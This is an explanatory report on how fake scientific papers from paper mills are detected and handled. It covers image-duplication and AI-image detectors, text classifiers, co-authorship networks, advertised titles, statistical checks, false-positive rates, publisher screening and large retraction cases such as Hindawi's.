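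The available numbers for Proofig, a rival product, come from the vendor. Proofig's *Image Duplication Detection* advertises that about one manuscript in three has "image integrity issues", a broader category than duplication, and that the tool catches rotated, flipped or cropped images. There seems to be no published independent test of its duplicate search. Experienced sleuths find both products useful. Elisabeth Bik, who did her earlier work by eye, now uses them, according to Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*.

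### One blot in two dozen papers

In 2018 Jana Christopher, who checked images for the publisher FEBS Press, reported a group of submitted manuscripts with suspicious western blots. The experiments were unrelated, and the authors apparently were too, but the blots had identical backgrounds and very similar bands. Somebody had probably pasted bands from one collection onto the same empty background. Bik and other sleuths later found many more such groups, and by March 2021 they had listed more than 1,300 suspected mill papers.

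In November 2026, the *Journal of Cellular Biochemistry* retracted a 2019 study of erectile dysfunction in diabetic rats because its images also appeared in "many different articles by different author groups". Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (2026) reports 23 such articles. They appeared in at least ten journals and covered subjects including breast cancer, osteoporosis, lung disease and brain tumours. The PubPeer user Aquarius posted the matching blots side by side.

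A blot of rat tissue can't also be a blot of a human breast tumour, so at most one of these papers can have described its image correctly. It is less clear who produced the false labels, because each group could in principle have copied the picture from an earlier article. This becomes hard to believe as the number of groups grows, and there is sometimes direct evidence against it. If two papers each show a part of the original picture that the other lacks, neither group can have copied it from the other's paper, and both must have had access to a fuller version.

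Software can add to such a case by finding matches that people missed. *SILA*, which describes an image-analysis system, reports a test on a retraction notice that listed eight figures in seven papers as sharing content. The program found all eight and linked them to ten more that the notice didn't mention, including one match that appeared only after mirroring. Cardenuto and colleagues tried a similar approach on 4,869 papers, of which 121 were suspected mill products, and report that it grouped the suspected papers by the images they shared. This was a fairly easy test, since Bik had collected those papers because of their image problems.

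Repeated backgrounds also appear outside paper mills. Companies that sell antibodies publish blots to show that their products work. Li Huiyu (2026) reports in *Nearly 19,000 false images on antibody sellers' websites* that the research-integrity investigator Reese Richardson found almost 19,000 altered or fabricated images in the catalogues of 15 such companies. Some of the images had the same background behind bands in different places. One of the companies, Thermo Fisher Scientific, said that it was reviewing the images and had found no effect on how its antibodies perform. If an antibody doesn't work as advertised, a careful laboratory that uses it can publish a wrong result with a genuine blot.

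### Images with no original

A duplicate search works by matching two copies of an image, so it can't catch a mill that generates a new picture for each paper. Hand editing tends to leave straight edges and repeated patches, but "with AI-generated images, those hallmarks are gone", the image-integrity consultant Mike Rossner told Chemistry World. Such images have already got past reviewers at leading journals. In April 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a paper over a clinical image manipulated with AI, according to AIhub's *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI* (2026).

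People are poor at spotting images altered by AI. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, used an OpenAI image generator to alter 52 published pictures of western blots and of tumours grown in animals so that each showed the opposite result. They showed all 104 images to 24 researchers with doctorates who regularly review manuscripts. The reviewers were right 50.5% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They called 38.5% of the altered images fake, and the same share of the authentic ones. The team had discarded failed forgeries beforehand, so the result applies to the fakes a careful cheat would submit, not to everything a generator produces.

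In *GAN-Blot*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a generator of synthetic western blot images. Two molecular biologists and a specialist who had investigated image fraud failed to recognise 81% of its images as synthetic. The same three people recognised at least 90% of the images from three cruder generators, so they were not simply calling every image real.

Experience with the type of image helps somewhat. Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, tested whether 816 people could identify AI-generated microscope images of tissue. The participants were university students, despite the word "experts" in the title, according to PetaPixel's *Scientists Warns That AI Images May Cause Havoc in Medical Research* (2025). Those who had never worked with tissue images were right 55% of the time, compared with 70% for those who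 had.

Viewers are also more likely to notice fakes when told to expect them, and peer reviewers normally aren't told. In a study of generated X-rays, only 41% of radiologists noticed them unprompted, though average accuracy reached 75% once the researchers had explained the study's purpose (Radiological Society of North America, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*).

Software has not done much better. In *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, Gosselin (2025) tested three free detectors on 48 generated blots and 48 authentic ones from 2015. The most sensitive, Is It AI?, caught 96% of the fakes but also flagged 46% of the authentic blots. Hive Moderation flagged only 12.5% of the authentic blots but caught just 19% of the fakes. Illuminarty flagged 71% of the fakes and 58% of the authentic blots. If one blot in 200 were fake, Is It AI? would flag all or nearly all of the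 5 fakes in 1,000 blots, along with about 456 authentic ones, so only about 1% of the flagged blots would be fake. When Gosselin cropped the images from four lanes to two, the sensitivity of Is It AI? fell from 96% to 58%.

Luo and colleagues tested three commercial detectors, meant for general images, on newer forgeries. The best, AI or Not, scored 0.79, which is the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image. Illuminarty scored 0.485, about the same as guessing (0.5).

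Detectors made specifically for blots can fail on images from a generator that is new to them. Shao and colleagues tried two. One had separated real from fake images well on its own test set, but gave the new fakes much the same scores as real blots. The other comes in 120 configurations, whose median accuracy was 49.5%. None of the six general detectors they tried caught more than 31% of a random sample of the fakes. One of these, Effort, flagged 18% of the fakes and 29% of real published blots. The team also paid Imagetwin and Proofig to analyse a small set of the synthetic blots. Neither service identified any as AI-generated, but the set was too small to give an error rate for either product. *SciFigDetect* (2026) also reports that existing detectors lag far behind current generators for other kinds of scientific figure.

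### Impossible biology and original files

An image with no visible flaws can still show a biologically impossible result. Some widely used laboratory cell lines lack a working copy of a particular gene and so cannot make its protein. *Science sleuth finds "impossible proteins" in hundreds of papers* (Wen Lele, 2026) reports that David listed 20 such lines, searched for papers whose blots showed the missing protein anyway, and found 221. In 49 of them, the breast cancer line MCF-7 appeared to produce caspase-3, a protein involved in cell death that the line cannot make.

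This check needs no second copy of the image, so it would work as well on a generated blot as on a copied one. But a mismatch can have innocent explanations. The cells may have been a different line from the one on the label, or the antibody may have stuck to another protein of the same weight. Cell lines also change over time, and the cancer biologist Uri Ben-David has found wide genetic differences among 27 strains of MCF-7. David saw signs of paper mills, such as reused images and template text, in some of the 221 papers, but the share that came from mills is unknown. A forger who knows the biology can avoid the mistake.

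Luo and colleagues want reviewers to look for this kind of biological inconsistency and journals to require the original files at submission. The full membrane shows bands at other weights that the published strip leaves out, and the camera's file usually records the time and the device used. A forger would have to invent all of this and keep it consistent across every figure. But generators can produce whole membranes too, and anyone can edit a file's time stamp. The team did not test whether reviewers who see the originals detect more fakes.

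During ASM's pilot, staff asked for the underlying data when a problem required it, and most authors could explain or correct their figures. ASM withdrew its acceptance of six manuscripts whose authors gave no satisfactory explanation or could not produce the data. Some of those authors may have done the experiment and lost the files.

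## How are fake papers found when their words and images look normal?

Phrase and image searches won't catch a paper mill that proofreads its manuscripts and makes new pictures for each one, and someone who reads just one of its papers may see nothing wrong. But the mill still has to write in bulk, fill its author lists with strangers, advertise the author slots it sells and invent experimental results. Investigators have developed ways to look for each of these, usually by comparing a paper with thousands of others or with outside records.

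### Classifiers trained on retracted papers

Mills that write from templates produce papers that resemble one another even when every sentence is good English. A classifier is a program that learns such resemblances from labelled examples. Scancar, Byrne, Causeur and Barnett built one for cancer research (*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, *BMJ*, January 2026). They gave it only titles and abstracts because many full texts are behind a paywall.

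As examples of fakes, the team used 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database lists as paper-mill products. For the genuine examples, they chose an equal number of papers that seemed unlikely to be fake, since nobody has checked a large sample of cancer research for fraud. A third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no recorded mill retractions, and another third came from four leading journals, including *Cell*. Most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan. The team included these and 101 papers from Chinese institutions so that the program would not simply learn to recognise the English of Chinese authors.

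The classifier is based on BERT, a language model that is small by current standards. It splits each title and abstract into sentences, estimates the probability that each sentence comes from a mill paper, and averages the probabilities. The team set the flagging threshold to keep false alarms low.

In a first test on 551 papers kept out of its training, the classifier caught 239 of the 276 mill papers (a sensitivity of 87%) and correctly passed 263 of the 275 presumed genuine ones (a specificity of 96%). Sensitivity was again 87%, and specificity 99%, in a second test on 3,094 suspected mill papers that sleuths had listed for manipulated images and 3,100 new controls. The classifier also flagged 72% of 873 cancer papers in which earlier studies had found wrong gene sequences or cell lines. It had no access to the images or sequences, so these results are fairly strong evidence that papers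 with such faults also share a style of writing.

The team next ran the classifier on 2.65 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.9%. The share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, and the number of flagged papers peaked in 2022. Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the share passed 10% in 2022. It was highest for stomach cancer, at 22%, and below 2% in areas such as epidemiology and end-of-life care. The slight fall in flagged papers after 2022 may mean that publishers were rejecting more mill papers, but mills may also have switched to new templates written with AI. PubMed, the database the team used, is also slow to list recent papers.

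Scancar and colleagues stress that a flag means only that a paper resembles retracted ones. They calculate that if one in ten cancer papers came from a mill, about 30% of the flags would be wrong. They also cannot say what the classifier recognises, because BERT outputs a probability without an explanation.

The choice of genuine papers is also a problem, because the controls included almost no ordinary studies from provincial Chinese hospitals. Such studies have little in common with a paper in *Cell* or one from Stockholm. The classifier flagged 36% of all cancer papers from China, against 2% from the United States. The team finds some reassurance in the classifier's mistakes, since Chinese papers made up 90% of the mill papers it missed but only 47% of the papers tested. That comparison is weak because half of the papers tested were controls, few of them Chinese, so around nine in ten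 of the mill papers must have come from China. The classifier therefore missed Chinese mill papers at roughly the same rate as others, and the test couldn't measure how often it flags genuine Chinese papers.

The low figure for the early 2000s is better evidence for the classifier. Mills were rare then, and it flagged only about 1% of papers, so its false-alarm rate on those papers can't have been much above 1%. But the rate may be higher on recent papers, because subjects and styles have changed and mills choose fashionable subjects, such as microRNA, that honest researchers also write about.

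### Co-authors who never meet again

*Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (Porter and McIntosh, 2024) presents a method for detecting fake papers from patterns of co-authorship, without examining the papers' content. Honest collaborations tend to grow slowly. A doctoral student writes first with a supervisor and then with the supervisor's other students and colleagues, so many of a young researcher's co-authors have also written with one another. A paper mill's customers appear on the same paper because each bought a place on it, and they will probably never appear together again.

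The measure is the clustering coefficient, the share of possible pairs among a researcher's co-authors who have written together. Suppose a researcher has N co-authors in a year, and the network of the researcher and these co-authors contains E links, each joining two people who share a paper. N of the links lead to the researcher, which leaves E − N among the co-authors, out of N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. The coefficient is C = 2(E − N) / (N(N − 1)). Someone who writes all year with the same four colleagues scores 1. Someone who publishes 21 papers, each with four people who appear on none of the others, has 84 co-authors. Only 126 of their 3,486 possible pairs have written together, which gives a score of about 0.04.

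A low score alone isn't suspicious, since a statistician who advises many unrelated teams would also get one. Porter and McIntosh therefore searched the Dimensions database for people who met several conditions at once:

- They had published their first paper less than ten years earlier.
- They had more than 20 papers in a single calendar year.
- Their most frequent co-author was also fairly new to publishing.
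- Their network's combination of size and clustering was rare, occurring fewer than ten times that year.
- Joint papers connected them to the largest group of other people who met the conditions, as one would expect of regular customers of the same mills.

For 2020 to 2022, this left 2,056 researchers. The largest connected group grew from 0.002% of early-career authors in the years up to 2017 to 0.034% in 2022.

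Porter and McIntosh tested the method on 3,739 papers that the Problematic Paper Screener had listed for tortured phrases or for citing other problematic papers. A suspect researcher was an author of 10% of the listed papers and 1.2% of randomly chosen ones, roughly an eightfold difference. Suspects also appeared on 7.4% of papers that journals had retracted for breaches of research integrity. The headline result, that 37% of the listed papers had a connection to suspects, uses a looser standard that counts every paper with an author who had ever written with a suspect, and 16% of the random papers also met it.

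One method uses only wording and the other only names, so the eightfold difference is good evidence that both detect some of the same trade. The difference doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the 2,056 researchers bought or sold anything. Porter and McIntosh insist that someone examine each case individually.

The method misses a great deal, since nine in ten of the listed papers had no suspect among their authors. A physician who buys one paper to get a promotion never comes near 20 papers in a year, and a busier customer can also fall short if the purchases are split across two calendar years. Of the listed papers with authors in Pakistan, 94% had at least a loose connection to the suspects, compared with 25% of those with authors in China. Porter and McIntosh suggest that some mills sell places one at a time, while others sell a whole paper to a single team, which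 then looks like any other group of colleagues.

Innocent people can also appear in these networks. A lead author may sell a place on a genuine study without telling the colleagues who did the work, and those colleagues then become co-authors with a mill's customer.

Porter and McIntosh also looked for friendly reviewers. They found 741 early-career researchers who had each recorded more than 250 peer reviews in three years, and 51% of them had co-written a paper with a suspect. That could mean the network supplies its own reviewers. But they didn't compare these reviewers with equally active researchers who review less, and people with many co-authors are more likely to have written with any given person, including a suspect.

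Journals can see how an author list changed before publication, which no outside database can show. In October 2026 the Elsevier journal *Computers in Biology and Medicine* retracted 13 papers, four of them by a former editor-in-chief. The notices listed suspicious authorship changes and irrelevant citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Computing journal retracts 13 papers, including four from past EIC* (2026).

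### Titles on sale

A paper mill's public sales offers can help identify its papers even when they look unconnected. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin traced a Russian mill's papers through its offers. In a summary for the Peer Review Congress, she pointed out that the mill tailored each paper and spread them over 154 journals, so no single journal could notice a pattern.

*Unscrupulous practices of paper mills*, from the University of West Bohemia, reports that paper-mill investigators had focused almost exclusively on journals. In computing, however, a paper at a good conference can count as much as a journal article. Abalkina, Marie Kunešová, Yagmur Ozturk and Solal Pirelli therefore searched the conference proceedings of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes about 350,000 conference papers a year.

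The team collected 4,407 titles that sellers had advertised between 2021 and 2025 in more than 200 channels and groups on Telegram, WhatsApp and Facebook. They used software to search IEEE proceedings for identical or nearly identical titles, and people assessed the matches. They identified 2,062 papers from 366 conferences, so nearly half of the advertised titles had been published. Ozturk told Berroir (2026), in *« Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés »*, that the team had expected to find around a hundred offers.

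Ozturk described sellers' websites that work like holiday rental sites, where a customer picks a conference date and sees which papers are available. Some sellers discounted bulk purchases or ran promotions on national holidays. According to Wang Fang, a first authorship cost between 43 and 400 dollars. That is well below the median price in the *BuyTheBy* dataset. Richardson and colleagues found that one mill in that dataset advertises almost nothing except IEEE conference papers and articles in small regional journals.

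The matched papers are a tiny part of IEEE's output, but at one conference they made up 23.51% of the proceedings. Of the 109 conferences with at least five matches, 95 were in India. About 93% of the papers had an Indian co-author, and 22% had a co-author from a single Indian university that requires publications for a doctorate. Some of this concentration may come from the search, since the team looked only at offers in English. Ozturk expects that searching social networks used in China would have given somewhat different results.

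IEEE often only sponsors these conferences. A local organisation receives the submissions, arranges the reviews and sends IEEE the finished papers. Li Huiyu reports that IEEE has the right to inspect the review process but usually does so only after a problem arises.

A matching title shows that somebody offered places on a paper, but not who paid or whether the research is false. The team also found that co-authors often came from unrelated institutions in different countries and had never worked together before. Many papers cited works unrelated to their subject. At some IEEE conferences, up to 73% of all papers had exactly six authors. Abalkina suspects this is because IEEE's website seems to favour the first six names, and buyers may not want to pay for a seventh place that few people will see.

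*Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published* (Brainard, 2026) reports that IEEE had retracted only 66 of the papers by August 2026. In October, IEEE retracted 1,417, which research-integrity experts called the largest single batch by any academic publisher. That brought the total to 1,622 of the 2,062. According to the notices, the papers may have been sold. IEEE says it reviewed them with new screening technology and that they make up less than 0.06% of its conference papers over six years (Research Information, *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review*).

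That percentage covers only the papers that IEEE retracted in this batch, so it is not an estimate of how many papers mills placed at its conferences. Sellers delete many adverts after a few weeks or months, and the team probably saw only some of them. The method also misses mills that change a title after the sale or deal with customers in private. Its great advantage is that it doesn't depend on the quality of the fake. A saved copy of the advert would expose even a paper with perfect English and plausible data.

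### Citations without readers

Mills sell citations as well as papers. A writer paid to cite a customer's article needs only its title and can add it to any reference list, which helps explain the irrelevant citations in the IEEE papers. Honest researchers generally look at an article before citing it, so a widely cited article should also have many readers.

Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that an October analysis of more than 33,000 articles in cancer journals found thousands with unusually high citation counts and low readership, and attributed them to paper mills.

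A paper can have many citations and few recorded readers even if nobody bought the citations. Download counts and similar measures miss people who got a copy from a colleague or another website, and authors sometimes copy a reference from someone else's list without opening the work. Bought citations are also weak evidence that the cited paper is fake, since a researcher can do a sound study and then pay to make it look influential. If the buyer of a fabricated paper wanted only a line on a CV, the paper may have no citations, and this method would miss it.

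### Numbers that cannot be right

Another kind of check tests whether a paper's results are possible. Nicholas Brown and James Heathers, the sleuth who proposed the one-in-seven estimate, published a simple one called GRIM in 2017. Suppose 25 people each rate something with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their ratings add up to a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. It could be 3.44 or 3.48, but not 3.47. Anyone can do this check with a calculator, but it only works for groups of fewer than 100 people, because in larger groups every average with two decimal places is possible.

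Another tool, statcheck, checks p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Papers usually also report the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. Statcheck recalculates the p-value from these two numbers and flags a paper that reports a different one.

An impossible number is certainly an error, so these checks are more definite than a classifier's score. But a typing mistake can produce an impossible number as easily as fraud can. Someone who invents a full spreadsheet of measurements and calculates the averages correctly will also pass both tests.

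Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, try to detect tables that a language model has made up. They reason that a model can easily imitate the headings and row labels of a results table, because it has seen so many, but that the numbers are harder to imitate. A table from a real experiment might show a new method doing better on one test and worse on another, by uneven amounts.

TAB-AUDIT compares how predictable a table's labels and numbers are by using perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each successive piece of the text. TAB-AUDIT makes two versions of the table. One keeps the headings and labels but replaces every number with a placeholder, and the other keeps only the numbers, written digit by digit. An old language model, GPT-2 in the best version of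 the system, scores both. A large gap between the scores means that the labels are conventional but the numbers are unusual for a table of that kind.

The program also checks whether tables are too neat. Made-up tables more often repeat a value or have columns that rise steadily from top to bottom than real ones do, and they vary less in their number of decimal places. The program takes the median of each feature across all the tables in a paper, and a random forest combines these medians into one score.

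To train and test TAB-AUDIT, Huang and colleagues collected 1,012 recent human-written computer science papers on language processing. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 976 papers on similar topics, with invented experimental results. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 tables had trouble recognising the invented ones, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With its threshold set to wrongly flag about 5% of the human papers, TAB-AUDIT caught 93% of the GPT-4o papers.

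It did much worse on papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2, which was not used in its training. It caught only 22% of these 197 papers at the same false-alarm rate. Most of what it had learned about fabricated tables was evidently specific to one generator. Huang and colleagues also warn that taking the median can hide a single fabricated table among several real ones.

The test has a more basic gap, because it included no human-written papers with invented tables and no papers in which an AI system ran a real experiment and reported the results. Every paper in it was either written by people, and presumably honest, or generated by a model with no experiment behind it. TAB-AUDIT may therefore be detecting tables that a model wrote rather than results that nobody measured. If so, a journal that receives honest work by AI systems could wrongly flag that work as fake.

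### The text, the people, the sale and the data

Each of these methods can catch a fraud that the others would miss. If a lead author sells a place on a genuine study, the wording and numbers will be sound, and only an advert or an odd set of co-authors can expose the sale. A researcher who invents data while working alone needs no advert and may have ordinary co-authors, so the evidence has to come from the numbers or images. If a mill sells a whole paper to one hospital team without advertising it, a classifier may still detect the template.

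These methods also differ in what a flag is evidence of. A classifier's flag means that a paper resembles known paper-mill papers, a flag from network analysis means that an author's career is unusual, and only an advert is direct evidence of a sale. Checks on numbers come closest to testing whether anyone did the experiment, but they can only count against a paper, because a made-up table can pass all of them.

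## How far can a flag be trusted, and what happens to flagged papers?

How often a flag is right depends on how common fake papers are among those screened, as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake papers and passes 95% of sound ones. If it screens 10,000 papers and 2% are fake, it flags 180 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 sound papers, so only about 27% of its 670 flags are right. If 20% of the 10,000 are fake, it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fakes and 400 of the 8,000 sound papers, so about 82% of its flags are right.

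This percentage is the positive predictive value (PPV). If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the base rate, all written as fractions, then

PPV = sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b))

The same result follows from odds, because a flag multiplies the odds that a paper is fake by s/(1 − c), which is 18 for this detector. Starting odds of 2 to 98 become 36 to 98, so a flagged paper is still more likely to be genuine than fake. Specificity would have to be about 99.8% for nine in ten flags to be right at a base rate of 2%. But if half of a field's papers are fake, as Jennifer Byrne believes of noncoding RNA in cancer, about 95% of the original detector's flags are right.

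If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the paper, the chance that the paper is fake rises from 27% to 87%, provided that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two programs that both react to formulaic English do not meet that condition, but a text detector and a check for duplicated images come much closer. If a single flag is enough to put a paper under suspicion, adding detectors also puts more sound papers under suspicion. With 20 detectors that are each 95% specific and make unrelated mistakes, 64% of sound papers would get at least one flag.

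### Sound papers under suspicion

Specificity is an average over authors, and it may be lower for people who write in a second language. They often rely on stock phrases and on software that translates or corrects their English, which can make a sound paper resemble a mill's. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 15% of their sound papers instead of 5%. At a base rate of 2%, only 11% of the flags on their papers would be correct. If mills have many customers in the author's country, the base rate there is higher and more of the flags are correct, but an honest author is still three times as likely as usual to be wrongly flagged. The size of any such gap is mostly unknown. The test of the cancer-paper classifier, for example, included too few ordinary Chinese studies to measure it.

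The harm to a wrongly flagged author depends on what people do with the flag. If an editor investigates and finds nothing wrong, the author loses some time. A public accusation is harder to undo. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), which draws on interviews with 18 specialists at 13 organisations, warns that publicising concerns before a publisher finishes its inquiry can damage authors who are later cleared. STM represents publishers, who have their own reasons to prefer private complaints. Sleuths often go public because their private complaints go unanswered, as Steven Zielske's did when he wrote to journals about SNHG1.

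A retraction based on a bad flag is worse still, especially where employers count publications. Spectrum's *The retraction files* reports that a neuroscience journal retracted 13 papers at once after a detection method flagged them. The method has since come into doubt.

### Screening before publication

Publishers increasingly try to stop fake papers before they appear. One publisher interviewed by STM's consultants checks each manuscript when it arrives, after revision, and again before acceptance. Some problems, such as a peer review with no substance or a change made during revision, only become visible late. Staff then assess the flagged manuscripts. Some large publishers employ more than 100 people on research integrity, but the interviewees still said that too many false positives create an unsustainable workload.

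Smaller publishers can't afford such a team, and even a large one sees only its own submissions. The STM Integrity Hub, launched in May 2022, addresses both problems by giving publishers shared access to detection tools. Elsevier and Springer Nature contributed software they had developed for their own use, and firms such as Adam Day's Clear Skies supply other tools. Each publisher decides what to do about a flag.

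The Hub can also detect duplicate submissions. Most publishers forbid sending one manuscript to several journals at once, but a mill can do this and take the first acceptance, while each editor sees what looks like an ordinary submission. Library Learning Space's *Pilot program will detect duplicate submissions that may indicate paper mill activity* (2023) reports that the Hub began testing a check across publishers in October 2023, with IEEE, Sage and Taylor & Francis among the first to join. UKSG's *STM Integrity Hub launches new research integrity tool* describes it as the first automatic check to work across different publishers and editorial systems.

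At first the duplicate check compared only details such as titles and abstracts, which a mill can easily reword for each journal. Elsevier has since supplied software that compares the full text, as *A community driven boost for research integrity* describes. A duplicate is good evidence that somebody broke the journals' rules, but it doesn't prove that a mill was involved, because an impatient author with real data can break them too.

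In January 2026, Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) reported that the Hub was intercepting about 1,000 suspected mill submissions a month. More than 35 publishers were using it to screen about 125,000 papers a month with 15 tools. STM (2025) had published the same figures the previous September.

The count doesn't show how many mill papers got through. If 2% of the 125,000 papers came from mills, that would be 2,500 a month. If all 1,000 interceptions were correct, the Hub would have caught 40% of those and missed 1,500. If 5% came from mills, it would have caught 16%. But some of the 1,000 may have been sound, since STM counts submissions intercepted on suspicion.

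By June 2026 the Hub had grown to more than 50 publishers, 20 tools and 200,000 papers a month, according to STM (2026), which still gave the number of interceptions as about 1,000. STM may not have updated that number, because the June document still gives September 2025 as the date of its data. If the number is current, the intercepted share fell from 0.8% to 0.5%, which could mean that mills sent fewer papers, that they got better at passing the checks, or that the new members attract fewer fakes.

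The figure of 1,000 a month is also not an industry total. Springer Nature says in *Putting Integrity at the Heart of Springer Nature* that one of its teams identified over 83,000 paper-mill papers in two years, or nearly 3,500 a month. A mill can also send an intercepted manuscript to a journal outside the Hub, whose members are a small part of the world's thousands of publishers.

### From a PubPeer comment to a retraction

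Once a paper is published, the process usually starts when a reader complains on PubPeer or to the journal. Some publishers have alerts for new comments on their papers. The journal's staff examine the evidence, ask the authors for an explanation and often ask their university to investigate. While doubts remain, the editor can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers about the paper without withdrawing it. The journal may eventually clear, correct or retract the paper.

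STM's interviewees said a clear case of plagiarism might take weeks to resolve, while a case with many authors, disputed facts or a university investigation can last years. Lawyers and privacy rules also limit what a journal can disclose during an investigation.

Retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, according to Retraction Watch database figures that Wen Lele (2026) cites in *NASEM urges academic journals to correct errors faster*. Journals don't usually disclose when they first heard of a problem, so nobody knows how much of that time passes before anyone notices it and how much afterwards.

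The US National Academies' *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, published in November 2026, proposes time limits for handling complaints about papers. Journals should assess a complaint within four weeks, according to LaLIST's *Les articles de recherche erronés devraient être rétractés plus rapidement* (2026). The report also asks editors to finish most reviews within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months, and to look for problems themselves instead of waiting for complaints, according to Wen. Guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics ask only for a prompt response. The proposed limits are for complaints about a single paper, but a mill case often involves dozens or hundreds.

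The committee also wants people to stop treating retraction as proof of misconduct, so that authors who have made an honest mistake are less afraid to correct it. The National Academies postponed the committee's report by five days because some authors' first names were wrong in its references. Staff checked every citation and found that the works were real and relevant, according to the Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026).

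Few journals move that fast. Retraction Watch's *Give or take a year or two* (2024) compares two papers with the same corresponding author. Springer Nature retracted one long before Wiley retracted the other, and Wiley did not immediately explain the delay. The clean-up has lasted years at *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal where a survey found problem images in more than a quarter of the papers sampled. The company that runs Web of Science put the journal on hold in 2024 and removed it from the index in May 2025. Taylor & Francis stopped taking new submissions that July. It retracted another 119 papers in October 2026 and was still investigating, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

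### Hindawi and Wiley

The largest clean-up so far was at Hindawi, a publisher that made its articles free to read and charged authors to publish them. The American publisher Wiley bought it in January 2021. Many of Hindawi's articles appeared in special issues, collections on one theme run by a guest editor instead of the journal's usual ones. Guest editors can attract papers the journal would not otherwise receive, and each extra article could bring Hindawi another fee.

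A guest editor also has a large say in what gets published. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who blogs as deevybee (2023), describes how corrupt guest editors used fake peer review to fill special issues with fraudulent papers and irrelevant citations. She says some of the papers were too absurd for anyone to take seriously. Mills increased their profit on each paper by exploiting Hindawi's publication fee waivers. Bishop argues that a publisher paid per article has less reason to be strict.

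*The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, by the sleuth James Heathers (writing as jamesclaims), points to several public reports of paper-mill activity in Hindawi journals from before either company noticed the problem. Special-issue scams had already hit other publishers.

In September 2022 Hindawi and Wiley announced that they would retract 511 papers from 16 journals. They linked the papers to peer review rings, groups of people who arrange favorable reviews for one another. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) reports that the publisher banned the people it had identified and shared its findings with the rest of the industry, because a ring shut out of one publisher can move to another.

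Hindawi stopped publishing special issues from mid-October 2022 to mid-January 2023. The pause cost $9 million in revenue in one quarter, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023). In an April 2023 statement quoted by UKSG (2023), the publisher said it was retracting about 1,200 more papers, had added new checks and was designing a process for retracting papers in bulk.

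The figure of 1,200 was far too low. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023) reports that by December, Hindawi had retracted over 8,000 articles that year, more than all publishers combined had ever retracted in one year. Wiley expected to lose 35 to 40 million dollars in revenue over the financial year and decided to drop the Hindawi name. Hindawi's total retractions later passed 11,000, and Heathers puts them at about 11,300.

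Heathers, writing as jamesclaims in *The Hindawi Files. Part 3*, reports that law firms acting for shareholders also obtained $3.7 million from Wiley over the fall in its share price. He believes a working research-integrity programme would have cost less than that, and notes that Wiley's filings with the US financial regulator had never listed paper mills as a risk to its business.

Heathers blames Wiley for an enormous failure, and the early public warnings support him. But the number of retractions also reflects Wiley's decision to investigate in bulk. A publisher that printed as many fakes but looked for them less would have a much better record. It would also have avoided most of the expense, since Wiley's losses began when it paused special issues to deal with the problem.

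### Why retraction is a poor label

Most developers of detectors take their examples of fake papers from lists of retractions, many of which come from Hindawi. A review ring proves that nobody properly checked a paper, but not that its data are false, so a sound study from a corrupted special issue can end up in the training set as an example of a fake. A classifier trained on so many papers from one publisher may also learn the common topics of Hindawi's special issues instead of the habits of paper mills in general.

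Retraction labels can also change, because journals sometimes reinstate papers they have retracted. Elsevier does this most often, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds*. Because retraction takes years, the examples mostly show what mills were writing some time ago.

The papers chosen as genuine cause a different error, because some of them are fakes that nobody has caught. Suppose 5% of the "genuine" papers in a test set are really fake. The detector from the start of this section would correctly flag most of these, but the test would count those flags as false alarms. Its measured false-alarm rate would be about 9% when the true rate is 5%. Its measured sensitivity would probably be too high, because the papers labelled fake in the test are ones that somebody had already caught.

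### Papers that nobody retracts

Many fakes can remain uncaught or uncorrected even after a scheme becomes public. *Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026) describes a case that began in March 2022, when an academic complained on Twitter that a published paper had plagiarised theirs and that the journal was not responding. One of the suspect paper's authors had given two almost identical Hotmail addresses, and the paper thanked a funder that was missing from the usual registry, the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network of Dhaka, Bangladesh.

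A search for the name turned up more than 130 publications, all with the same graduate student as an author. He had also recorded 343 peer reviews. Two of the investigators contacted the University of Hong Kong, where he was studying. The university responded promptly, and he left his programme later that year. The network was an authorship-for-sale scheme, as Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) explains.

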